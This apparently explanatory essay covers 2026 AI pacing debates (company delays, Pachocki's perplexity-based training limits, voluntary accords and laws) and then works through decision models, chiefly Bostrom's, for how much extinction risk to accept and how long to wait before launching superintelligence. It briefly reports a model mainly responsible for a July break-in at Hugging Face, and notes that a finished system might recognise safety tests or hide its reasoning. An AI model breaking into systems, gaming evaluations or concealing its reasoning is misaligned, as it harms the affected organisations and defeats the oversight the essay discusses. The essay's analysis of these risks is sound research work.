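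Reuters reported the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision is the clearest case in the table of a company giving up a product, rather than delaying one, because of how a model behaved.

Not all other developers slowed down. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* summarizes the contrast in August. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on speed, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

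Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay two months later. His new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and he wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would hurt Anthropic somewhat, but far less than waiting alone would.

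Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its November stock-market flotation, so part of November's announcement was not new. The prospectus makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in one carries legal risk.

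Zvi Mowshowitz's deeper objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic pushes other developers to go faster by competing for the lead, even though it hopes to spread good practice by being a leading developer. He thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superhuman AI would require. The incidents don't show whether he is right, since careful operation would probably have prevented the July break-in but might not contain a much more capable system.

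### A limit that every developer would share

Pachocki proposed a more general rule in November. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor them. He suggested defining the level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (1 ÷ probability the model gives to the text)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

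If a model gives each correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity could be a useful warning signal because developers can measure it even when they don't know which new abilities to test for. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, Pachocki expects that AI could help make fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, advances that might outpace work on monitoring.

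Davidmanheim (2026) noticed a flaw in this measure the same day, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models both give a short sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second about 1.4, even though they predict the sentence equally well. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this, as long as everyone tested on the same text.

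Agreeing on the limit itself will be harder. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what "pacing" would mean in practice and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one in time.

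### Voluntary promises and binding rules

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the accord relies on companies to regulate themselves, and Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. A company that broke it would therefore risk only its reputation.

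Some safety requirements are legally binding. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and it allows large fines. In July the EU postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or later. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

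These laws make it harder to hide an incident like the one in July, but none sets a capability level at which a developer must stop. Rules about what companies may sell also do little to restrict models they use only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never intended for release. Stricter American rules may depend on the new Congress. Democrats made large gains in the November midterms, and some lawmakers want a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

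## Decision models: how much risk to accept and how long to wait

Making AI developers stop or slow down delays whatever benefits advanced AI would bring. Decision models weigh this delay against the risk it would remove. Their results range from waiting millions of years to launching at once despite a high chance of killing everyone, mostly because they include different people and different benefits.

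### If future people count in full

The case for patience starts from how much humanity could lose. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10 trillion stars. If people could settle all of it, with 10 billion living around each star, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. That seems to mean people should develop technology as fast as they can.

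Bostrom concluded instead that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-year delay loses less than a billionth of the future's potential value, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

This assumes that the delay is safe. On Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters, 1 in 10,000 per century, waiting 10,000 years would add about one percentage point of risk, as much as the wait was meant to remove. Human-made dangers make the justifiable wait much shorter. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI, which leaves nearly 7 per cent from other sources. If safe AI would end those other dangers, a one-point cut in AI risk justifies only about fifteen years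 of waiting.

Discounting distant benefits also greatly shortens the acceptable delay. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but at a constant 3 per cent a year, a four-month delay loses 1 per cent of the total value.

### If only people alive now count

More than two decades later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took what philosophers call a person-affecting view, asking what would be best for people who already exist. This is consistent with his 2003 paper, where he noted that anyone who holds such a view must balance safety against speed, since existing people may die of old age while they wait. In the 2026 paper, he compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient but offers the only chance of a long life.

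His simplest model allows two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when:

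(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97 per cent

In general:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI)

If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure comes from giving a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years, 40 expected years are worth about 18, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent.

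### How long to wait for safer AI

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year. At 10 per cent a year, for example, a 50 per cent risk becomes 45 per cent and then 40.5 per cent. Meanwhile, people keep dying. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

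risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40, or 0.025), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400, or 0.0007), and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year). With these numbers, the formula gives a risk of 19 per cent. At that level, another year of work would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die waiting for a launch that would have succeeded.

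The table applies the formula to several starting risks and rates of progress.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 4.6 years |
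| Risk at launch after any wait | 69% | 19% | 3% |

The wait is short when progress is fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and it can also be short when progress is slow, because people gain little by waiting. Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible. Discounting usually lengthens the wait in this model because it reduces the value of a very long life. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year extends the nine-year wait in the table to eleven years.

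A more detailed version splits the wait into the time before and after researchers first have a system capable enough to launch. Bostrom expects safety work to go very fast for the first few weeks or months after that point, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," because it can even be worth speeding up development beforehand to reach that point sooner.

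He adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four tests out of five. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. When tests are available, it is better to decide in advance which results would justify a launch than to fix a date, provided that whoever is in charge will act on bad results.

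The burst of progress is a reasonable assumption, but having the finished system would help less if it could recognise tests or hide its reasoning. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because they leave out future generations and assume that somebody can choose the launch date.

### What abundance alone would justify

Longer life accounts for nearly all of the 97 per cent. If AI also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would rise only to 98.6 per cent. The model is therefore much better evidence of how much risk a cure for ageing might justify than of how much ending scarcity might justify.

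To isolate the value of abundance, suppose AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. How much risk to accept then depends on how much better a richer life is. Economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

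Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and let being dead have a value of zero. A common assumption, called logarithmic utility, is that each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount:

value of a year of life = 6 + ln(*c*)

Today *c* is 1 and the value is 6. On this scale, a 1 per cent rise in consumption adds about 0.01, so a full year's consumption, valued at that rate, is worth 1 and a year of life is worth six times as much. If consumption rises tenfold, the value of a year becomes 6 + 2.3, or 8.3. Taking the risk is worthwhile if:

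(1 − *x*) × 8.3 > 6, which means *x* < 28 per cent

Extra consumption may lose its value faster than this. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Economists use a number called curvature for how fast this value falls. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 2, the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, and the formula becomes:

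value of a year of life = 7 − 1/*c*

A year of life is also worth 6 today, but a tenfold rise in consumption increases its value only to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13 per cent. A year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, so the highest acceptable risk never exceeds 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent.

| Consumption rises to | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, curvature 2 |
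|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |
| any amount, without limit | approaches 100% | 14% |

These figures are illustrative, and they favour AI because they assume that everyone gets the extra consumption at once and that consumption would never rise again without AI. If ordinary growth would have doubled consumption without AI, the limits for a tenfold rise fall from 28 to 19 per cent and from 13 to 6 per cent. The figures also compare launching AI with never having it, so a risk below the limit could still be worth reducing before launch.

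Poorer people would accept more risk because they have more to gain. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 26 per cent risk for a tenfold rise in consumption, twice the most the average American would accept. But poorer people are also the most likely to be left out of the transition, because they own the least.

People who agree on the value of consumption could still disagree about whether to launch, because estimates of the risk vary widely. The median AI researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent, which is below both limits for a tenfold rise, while MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent is far above them.

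### Why two economic models differ so much

Jones applies the same reasoning to AI that is dangerous for as long as people use it. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The left-hand side starts at 6, and the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side rises as people become richer, because another year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. With a curvature of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is 4 per cent.

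If AI carries a 2 per cent risk each year instead, the right-hand side is 5, already below 6, so people should never start. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures. He also finds that much larger risks become tolerable if AI reduces deaths from other causes, the same effect that produces Bostrom's result.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, seem far more cautious. They compare an economy under human control, which grows by 1.75 per cent a year, with one that AI takes over completely. In their main example, the AI economy grows by 30 per cent a year if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies immediately if it doesn't. They discount the future by 3 per cent a year. With logarithmic utility, they find that a planner acting for everyone should accept up to a 45 per cent risk of extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, which they consider realistic, the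 limit is about 1 in 100,000.

The second result depends mostly on how they measure the value of life. In their formula, life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people start out consuming about 47,000 times that level. For an American who spends $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. At a curvature of 2, such a person has almost nothing left to gain from consuming more, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption. With Jones's ratio of six instead, their equations give limits of about 8 per cent at a curvature of 2 and 59 per cent with logarithmic utility. The papers therefore disagree about AI much less than their headline numbers suggest.

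Logarithmic utility can also lead to strange advice. With the same growth and discount rates, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years after AI took over. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner would require at least 379 years. Few people would accept the 42-year trade-off on behalf of their children, which is a good reason to distrust the assumptions behind it.

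Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much safety is worth. With logarithmic utility, people in the fast-growing economy would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Because their consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, this would leave them only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. The researchers conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, they estimate the value of removing the risk, not how much another billion dollars of spending would reduce it.

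### Whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period

Both economic models treat a world without advanced AI as safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he later developed with Philip Trammell, assumes the opposite. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Faster growth can therefore reduce the total risk even if it raises the risk in the near term.

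Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year and will need another century of growth before it can afford good protection. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If growth is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10 per cent. The advantage disappears if faster growth also doubles the yearly risk.

According to Growiec and Prettner, risk in the later version increases with total consumption and falls as people spend a larger share of output on safety. Humanity can avoid extinction in the long run only if that share approaches 100 per cent fast enough. People wouldn't have to become poorer, because an economy that grew a hundredfold could spend 90 per cent of its output on safety and still leave them with ten times as much to consume. But people would have to choose to spend that much, and Growiec and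 Prettner point out that either poor coordination or an AI system whose goals became fixed before anyone understood the danger could prevent this.

The argument is strongest for dangers that last as long as humanity stays at a certain stage, such as the risk of nuclear war. It is much weaker for the danger of launching a misaligned system, which people face once, however soon they reach it. Reaching it sooner leaves less time for safety research.

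Binder's 2021 model weighs the risk of launching AI against the background risk people face while they wait. In the model, people should wait until another year of work would reduce the launch risk by only about as much as that year's background risk. Most of the difference between Bostrom's two papers comes from what counts as background risk. The risk that humanity dies out from something other than AI is about 0.07 per cent a year, based on Ord's estimates. The risk that a person alive today dies of any cause is about 2.5 per cent a year, so if that is the background risk, a year's delay has to reduce the launch risk by around 35 times as much to be worthwhile.

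### Who may accept the risk, and for whom

People cannot opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. A few companies or governments would decide for more than eight billion people with different interests, many of them children. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 8 years left to live would want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist, and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

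His rule also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. He notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who would die. In that case, the rule would permit a launch certain to kill 90 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, since that averages 140 years per person instead of 40. Almost nobody would accept this. The rule also assumes that everyone who survives gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people could afford it, the rule would still permit a 77 per cent risk, even though the other nine-tenths would face the same danger and gain no extra years.

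A failed launch could also be worse than death, for example if a permanent dictatorship kept people alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

Most people care about more than their own lifespan. Bostrom thinks their concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because people want their grandchildren to be safe but also want their parents to live longer. But many people also want humanity to continue after everyone alive today has died, and even a modest version of that wish makes a large difference. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, people who thought only of themselves would launch after nine years, at a risk of 19 per cent. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost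 twenty years and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent.

Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately sets this concern aside and leaves analysis that includes future generations for later work. Each of his two papers shows what follows from a particular view of who matters, but neither can show which view is right. Someone who gives some weight to both views would probably want to wait longer than the 2026 paper suggests.

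### Other routes to a longer life

The high limits in Bostrom's model depend on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best wait in the nine-year example would become about 15 years, and people would launch at a risk of 10 per cent.

Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which medicine lowers death rates to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. The best pauses become longer, but usually only slightly, because most of the safety gains come early and discounting still makes people impatient. With a lower discount rate, they can become very long. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, though that likelihood matters a great deal to younger people, who might live to benefit from it. Narrower AI systems could also produce it, if a pause exempted them.

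Some people hope that preserving their brains after death will let future doctors revive them. If that worked, dying during a pause would not end a person's chance of a long life. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so this possibility deserves only a little weight.

### Nobody knows how fast safety work reduces the risk

Whether the formula favours launching or waiting depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which no one has measured. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait under the formula is nine years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and zero if it falls by 1 per cent a year. People who lost faith in safety research would therefore have a reason to launch sooner, because the formula assumes that slow progress will stay slow. If more researchers or a different approach to building AI could speed it up, a decade of slow progress would be a reason to change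 the research before launching.

The calculations can also go wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to let people pause AI while they worked on safety. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had returned solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the new code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

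### Whether anyone can enforce a pause

In the timing models, if people decide to wait, everyone waits. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent if all developers complied, but would raise it to 30 per cent if the careful ones stopped and the others carried on. Even if the delay itself did no harm, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of full compliance was above 50 per cent.

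Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A national security exemption could move the work into military laboratories, with less public oversight. A pause could also continue indefinitely because there was always a reason to wait a little longer, especially if the people in charge were healthy and middle-aged and could wait a few more decades.

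Bostrom compares three ways to bring about a pause. A government ban or an international agreement could last long enough to matter, but either could become permanent. The leading developer could instead pause alone, which would need no new law and would end when a competitor caught up. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months at most. If safety work halved the risk every year, a three-month pause would reduce a 20 per cent risk only to about 17 per cent.
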